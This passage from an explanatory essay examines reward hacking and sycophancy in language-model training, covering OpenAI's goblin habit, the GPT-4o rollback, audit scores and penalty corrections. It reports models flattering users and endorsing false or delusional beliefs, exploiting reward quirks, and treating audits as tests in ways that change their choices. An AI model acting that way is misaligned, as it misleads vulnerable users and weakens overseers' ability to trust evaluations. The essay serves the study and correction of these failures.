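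This essentially measures the reward gap, using a word search to identify the feature. Comparing answers to the same task is important because tasks that prompt more mentions of goblins may also earn higher scores. Suppose answers to fantasy-writing tasks always score 8 and answers about taxes always score 4, with or without goblins. If 90% of the goblin answers and 10% of the others come from fantasy tasks, the goblin answers average 7.6 and the others 4.4. The difference of 3.2 disappears when we compare each answer only with answers to the same task.

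This method uses answers that the policy wrote naturally, so they can differ in more than one way, unlike those in a controlled-pair test. An answer with a goblin may also contain more jokes, and the jokes may have raised its score. The cause of the higher score matters little for predicting what training will do, because a feature that accompanies high scores can spread without having caused them. But a developer who wants to repair the reward needs to know whether it gives higher scores to goblins or to playful writing in general.

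The 76.2% is a share of datasets and does not give the size of the gap. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but 21 is the smallest number that could produce this percentage, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI looked at more than one reward signal, and the calculation treats the datasets as independent.

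### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature mentions increased during training in answers with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For instance, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% of the rest. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but it affects people who never chose the Nerdy personality.

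The habit also entered later training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. The search turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Once a habit is in the examples, the usual safeguards against drift offer less protection. The next model learns the habit by imitation before reinforcement learning begins, so it becomes part of the new base policy. A KL penalty penalizes losing the habit as well as strengthening it, and a novelty alarm calibrated on the new base policy does not flag goblins.

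Even the original increase might have been hard to see in such measures. If the share of answers with a goblin rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.014 nats. OpenAI notes that no failing evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric pointed to the problem.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

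A single goblin can be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI says. The fault, as with mode collapse, was in the repetition.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI gives relative changes without the underlying rates. A 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers, or from 4 to 11 per thousand. For the GPT-4o update, the company published no measurement of how much more often the model agreed with users.

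OpenAI also reports no experiment that isolates a cause. For GPT-4o, such an experiment would repeat the training without the thumbs reward, keep the other changes, and compare the sycophancy of the two versions. The company named several changes that may have contributed, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

The evidence about the goblins is stronger because it includes a measured preference in a particular reward and a matching trend during training. But the drop in mentions after Nerdy's retirement adds little. Removing the personality would have cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the rest of the model had stayed the same, provided Nerdy's users then saw goblins mentioned as often as other users did. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's later correction doesn't isolate the reward's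 effect, because the company changed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

### What it means that both were noticed

An optimist can point out that people noticed both exploits, even though neither was an outlier, and that OpenAI acted on them. The GPT-4o rollback began within four days of the first release. The goblin investigation traced a minor habit to one reward among many and gave the company new tools for auditing behavior.

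But both were unusually easy to notice. The flattery was so extreme that users objected publicly, and "goblin" is a distinctive word that a simple search can count. A policy that endorsed false beliefs slightly more often would have no such keyword, and the users it misled would have little reason to complain about agreeable answers. Developers write post-mortems only about the exploits they find, so two successful investigations are little evidence of how many go unnoticed.

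The rollback also removed only the visible increase in sycophancy. According to The Decoder, the restored March version was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun receiving emails in March from users who felt the chatbot understood them as nobody had before. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases don't measure the effect of the April update, but they suggest why restoring the previous version didn't fully fix the problem.

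### Sycophancy in newer models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow concerns about behavior to block a release even when A/B results looked good. Developers now report some results in system cards, which describe a model's testing at release.

Anthropic uses an automated audit called Petri, which scores unwanted behavior from 1 to 10 based on how often it occurs and how severe it is, with lower scores being better. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report on that model's card, says Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Expert testers still found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". As with GPT-4o, human testers described a weakness that a favorable overall score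 could hide.

Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, slightly more often. A test that counted only flattery would have missed that side effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations with difficult users. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. Those conversations probably underrepresent false answers that pleased the user, because people flag the errors they notice. The card's discussion of safety, health, hallucinations and alignment describes no test specifically for sycophancy.

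OpenAI does correct for one familiar exploit, unnecessary length. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Audit scores may also fail to predict behavior in ordinary use if models recognize the audit, a concern raised by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

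The length of a conversation matters too. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users with delusional beliefs. The models correctly criticized the delusional claims in isolation but affirmed them in conversation. When told to be honest, a model disagreed explicitly, but the disagreement faded within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject. The tests were small, and most used only Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra suspects, but has not tested, that a model's own earlier agreement leads it to agree again. If so, a test that grades one reply to each false belief would underestimate how often the model agrees over a long conversation.

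## Choosing a correction

When a test shows that a model agrees with users too readily, developers can change how people judge the answers, or keep the labels and change the reward. The best choice depends on the source of the error. Collecting more labels from the same raters is often the easiest remedy to arrange, but it won't correct a mistake that most of those raters make.

### More labels from the same raters

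In the running example, 62% of raters prefer an answer that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it. A developer who collects few labels may get the right verdict by luck. With 11 labels on a pair, the majority favors the corrective answer about 20% of the time. With 101 labels, that happens less than 1% of the time.

More labels also let the developer predict the policy's behavior more accurately, but they don't improve it. At a pressure of 4, sampling error in the reward gap means a policy trained on 100 labels could agree between 57% and 88% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between 74% and 77%.

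### Better judgment where raters go wrong

A careful review costs much more than a quick judgment. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically earned £13 an hour. At that rate, a fifty-minute review like those in McAleese and colleagues' study costs about £11, the price of 18 quick judgments at £0.60 each. Specialists usually charge more, so the real difference is larger.

Suppose a careful judge is right 85% of the time on every kind of pair. The table compares one such judgment with 17 quick ones, assuming the quick raters vote independently.

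| | Correct on ordinary pairs | Correct on false-belief pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One quick judgment | 80% | 38% |
| Majority of 17 quick judgments | 99.7% | 15% |
| One careful judgment | 85% | 85% |

Developers should use an audit to find the kinds of prompt on which a false belief leads most raters to the wrong answer, and use careful judgments there. One careful judgment on a pair of this kind is more useful than any number of quick votes. Quick votes are the better use of money on ordinary pairs.

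Relabeling need not be expensive. If careful judges favor the correction 85% of the time, replacing about a quarter of the labels on false-belief prompts splits the overall vote evenly. In a dataset of 33,000 pairs, 5% of which involve false beliefs, that means relabeling about 420 pairs, which would take 350 hours and cost about £4,600 at the crowdworkers' rate. Replacing all 1,650 labels would take about 1,400 hours and change the reward gap from 0.49 in favor of agreement to 1.73 in favor of correction. Developers would also have to pay to find the false-belief prompts.

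Clearer instructions are the cheapest way to improve raters' judgment, and they helped in studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues. But telling raters to watch for flattery can lead them to penalize justified agreement, so developers should test that instruction on prompts where the user is right.

Instructions help only if raters can recognize the error. To check a specialist claim, raters may need sources, more time or relevant training. Model-written critiques can point out mistakes that raters overlook, as CriticGPT's did, although CriticGPT also invented some of the problems it reported.

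Most of this evidence shows that raters found more errors or agreed more closely with researchers, but it doesn't show how much less often a policy trained on the improved labels would endorse a false belief.

### Separating the person who asks from the person who rates

Developers can also have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers, which Shapira and colleagues expect to reduce sycophancy. This helps when raters favor agreeable answers because they share the user's false belief, but not when they favor them because agreement seems kinder.

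Using independent raters would help most when few people share the user's misconception. Suppose people who hold the misconception choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 40% of the time. If users who hold the misconception rate answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If a fifth of independent raters hold it, the agreeing answer wins only 46%, and the reward favors correction. But if four-fifths of them hold it, the agreeing answer still wins 64%.

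### The smallest sufficient penalty

When developers can't fix the labels, they can subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief.

Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. Replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-t\lambda}$, where $t$ is the optimization pressure. With $m_1$ and $m_0$ again standing for the average of $e^{tr}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, the odds of agreement after training become

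$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}\, e^{-t\lambda}$$

Agreement stays at its original rate, $p$, when the last two factors multiply to 1. Solving for the penalty gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero if training would not have increased agreement without it. If every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correction, then $m_1/m_0 = e^{t\Delta}$ and the smallest sufficient penalty is $\Delta$. In the example where agreement rises from 30% to 76%, this penalty is 0.5.

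| Penalty on agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 5% |

The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the unpenalized policy among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy does. The penalty changes only the balance between agreeing answers and corrections. It preserves the relative probabilities within each group, so the policy keeps whatever else it learned about writing a good correction. Reducing the optimization pressure to 1 would hold agreement to 41%, but it would also weaken training on the 95% of prompts that state no false belief.

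The average reward gap can be a poor estimate of the necessary penalty when the two groups' score distributions have different shapes. In the earlier example where a tenth of the agreeing answers scored very badly, no penalty is necessary based on the average gap, but the formula gives 0.46 at a pressure of 4. In the example where a few corrections scored far above every agreeing answer, the average gap is 0.85, but the necessary penalty is 0.33 at a pressure of 1 and zero at a pressure of 4.

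Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that holds average agreement at the base rate. Agreement can still vary widely between prompts. Suppose half of the false-belief prompts have a reward gap of 1 and the other half have no gap. At a pressure of 4, a single penalty of 0.71 keeps average agreement at 30%, but the policy agrees 58% of the time on the first half and 2% on the second.

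The formula also requires developers to know which beliefs are false. If they penalize all agreement, they discourage correct answers too. Suppose the user is right, the base policy agrees 70% of the time, and the reward is 0.3 higher for agreeing. Training at a pressure of 4 would raise agreement to 89%. With a penalty of 0.5 on every agreeing answer, the same training would lower it to 51%.

Finally, training requires a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that users and models often express a position indirectly, and that a policy can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers in the main example. With a penalty of 0.5, actual agreement rises from 30% to 49%, because the undetected answers keep their full reward, but detected agreement falls from 24% to 17%. Developers who relied on the detector to evaluate the result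 would conclude that the correction had worked.

### A test of a sycophancy penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty on feedback about poems. To detect sycophancy, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 labeled examples. Some came from film-review questions in which the user was sometimes right, so that the probe would not classify all agreement as sycophancy. It classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

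The researchers subtracted the probe's score from the reward as a penalty, scaled so that it varied three-quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt. They then used best-of-N, with up to 32 answers from the language model OpenChat-3.5, to select comments on 300 poems.

For each poem, the user said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the model's comments in the "like" and "dislike" conditions were more positive than its comment when the user gave no opinion. If the user's opinion has no effect, this should happen equally often in both conditions, so the difference between the two rates measures sycophancy.

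With UltraRM, a reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, sycophancy rose as N increased, but with the penalty it fell. Selection with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. This shows why developers should measure a reward model's bias before correcting it.

The experiment supports using a penalty, but it doesn't test how small the penalty can be and still work. Papadatos and Freedman chose the penalty's strength from the spread of the scores. A poem has no correct evaluation to compare the comments with, and they did not measure whether the selected comments were as useful as before. A reward that favored bland, neutral comments could pass their test. They note that other researchers have found probes brittle, and that the method requires access to the reward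 model's internals.

It also remains unclear how well probes separate justified from unjustified agreement in other reward models. Fein and colleagues' classifiers did this poorly.

### When optimization moves to another feature

Penalizing one feature can make another more rewarding, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting.

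| | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strong penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on open questions. The model was 56% accurate on these questions both before training and after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the drop. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems.

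Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the policy hedging less. Reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, and hedges add words. At the strongest setting, a nine-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers the score by 0.72 points, so training further favors leaving it out.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's answers when they were more confident, or whether the policy refused more questions. Results varied considerably between training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest setting. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. It is good evidence that a length penalty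 can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence of how the damage happens.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Sycophancy showed no clear change in the training experiment, but the models were already changing their answers under pressure about 70% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

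Corrections for sycophancy have side effects too. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a 2023 post, describes changing the activations of a Llama 2 chat model to make it less sycophantic. The model sometimes became so disagreeable that it made factual errors.

### Why audit scores can't certify a correction

Developers often evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can, in general, distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. This holds even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

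A simplified version of their proof uses a reward that sums length, confidence and quality, where only quality matters. The correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so the corrected reward looks the same there whichever policy developers later train with it.

The base policy's answers can have different correlations. If the features are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature $\phi$ by

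$$-t\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\phi, \text{length})$$

At a pressure of 1, four base policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
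| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the audit data is identical in all four rows, because neither the data nor the rewards have changed.

The proof depends on the audit data differing from the base policy's answers. An auditor who samples from the base policy can still use the reweighting estimate described earlier, at least at moderate pressure. Audit scores can also still be informative despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

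A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction. They need to measure true quality and every unwanted feature that might change. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to record. The comparison can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.

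The researchers retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one of the reward models, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

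Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without shifting optimization to another feature. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the team's own retests. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy. Many of these corrections may have worked despite the missing evidence.

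To test a correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two base policies. Developers should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They should also check whether the correction has changed the spread of the reward scores, because that would act like a change in optimization pressure.

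If quality falls, developers can try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would suggest the original was too strong. If every strength makes the policy worse, the feature probably carried useful information and should not have been removed.

### The dispute over continual correction

Supporters of continual correction argue that developers can fix biases as they discover them. In the discussion of *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation*, one commenter predicted that obvious sycophancy would mostly disappear if developers told raters to avoid it, showed them examples, and trained on prompts likely to produce it. Later tests on Llama 2 gave this view some support, as fine-tuning against sycophancy reduced it to a very low rate.

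Critics reply that a correction is only as good as the judge who supplies it. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer well-written sycophantic answers. They see this as evidence that developers will need scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they can't reliably judge alone.

The same commenter accepted that human feedback fails when raters can't identify a bad answer even with help from AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many errors raters can recognize once they know what to look for. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were less reliable on misconceptions that were harder to spot.

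Suppose raters can recognize half of the false beliefs in a dataset. After new instructions, they choose agreement only 10% of the time on that half, but still 62% of the time on the other half. At a pressure of 4, a policy that initially agreed 30% of the time will almost never agree with the recognizable false beliefs and will agree with the others 76% of the time. The average is 38%, half of what it would have been without the instructions, so the correction looks like a partial success that another round could complete.

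But another round with the same raters makes the policy worse, because it reinforces the errors they miss, even though it removes the others. If developers measure the KL penalty from the latest policy, agreement with the unrecognized false beliefs rises to 96%, as in the earlier calculation for repeated rounds, and the overall average rises from 38% to 48%.

To measure how large each group is, researchers could choose misconceptions of varying difficulty and randomly assign raters to ordinary instructions, a warning about sycophancy, or the same warning with extra time and reliable sources. If the optimists are right, the warning alone will remove most of the preference for agreement, even on difficult misconceptions. If the critics are right, the warning will work on easy misconceptions, but difficult ones will require the sources.

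Comparing the labels would be informative on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 62% to 50%, researchers would need about 270 judgments per group at each level of difficulty. They could then train policies on each set of labels for several rounds and grade the policies against known answers.

Even if instructions work well, someone has to notice the bias and decide to act on it, which OpenAI did too late to stop the GPT-4o update.

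### From diagnosis to remedy

When an audit finds a bias, developers can narrow down the cause by asking a few raters to judge the same pairs under better conditions. They can start with clearer instructions, which are cheap, then provide sources or bring in specialists if the errors remain. A penalty makes most sense when relabeling would take too long or cost too much.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Remedy | What to check after training |
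|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters are right, but individual labels vary | Random label noise | More labels from the same raters | Accuracy on expert labels |
| Raters judge the policy's new answers correctly, but the reward model does not | Unfamiliar inputs | Comparisons of the current policy's answers | Errors on the next policy's answers |
| Raters judge controlled pairs correctly, but the reward model follows one feature | A shortcut in the training data | Pairs that separate the feature from quality | Cases where the feature is appropriate |
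| Raters correct themselves after a warning | They overlooked the error or gave it too little weight | Clearer instructions and examples | Prompts where the user is right |
| Raters remain wrong after a warning | They can't recognize the error | Sources, more time, specialists or critiques | Questions with known answers |
| Raters favor agreement mainly on their own prompts | They share the user's belief | Separate people to ask and to rate | Misconceptions common among raters |
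| Experts also disagree, and no fact settles the matter | Differences in taste | A decision about whose preferences to serve | Satisfaction among different groups of users |
| The labels are wrong, but relabeling is impractical | Systematic label error | A penalty with a reliable detector | Correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy |
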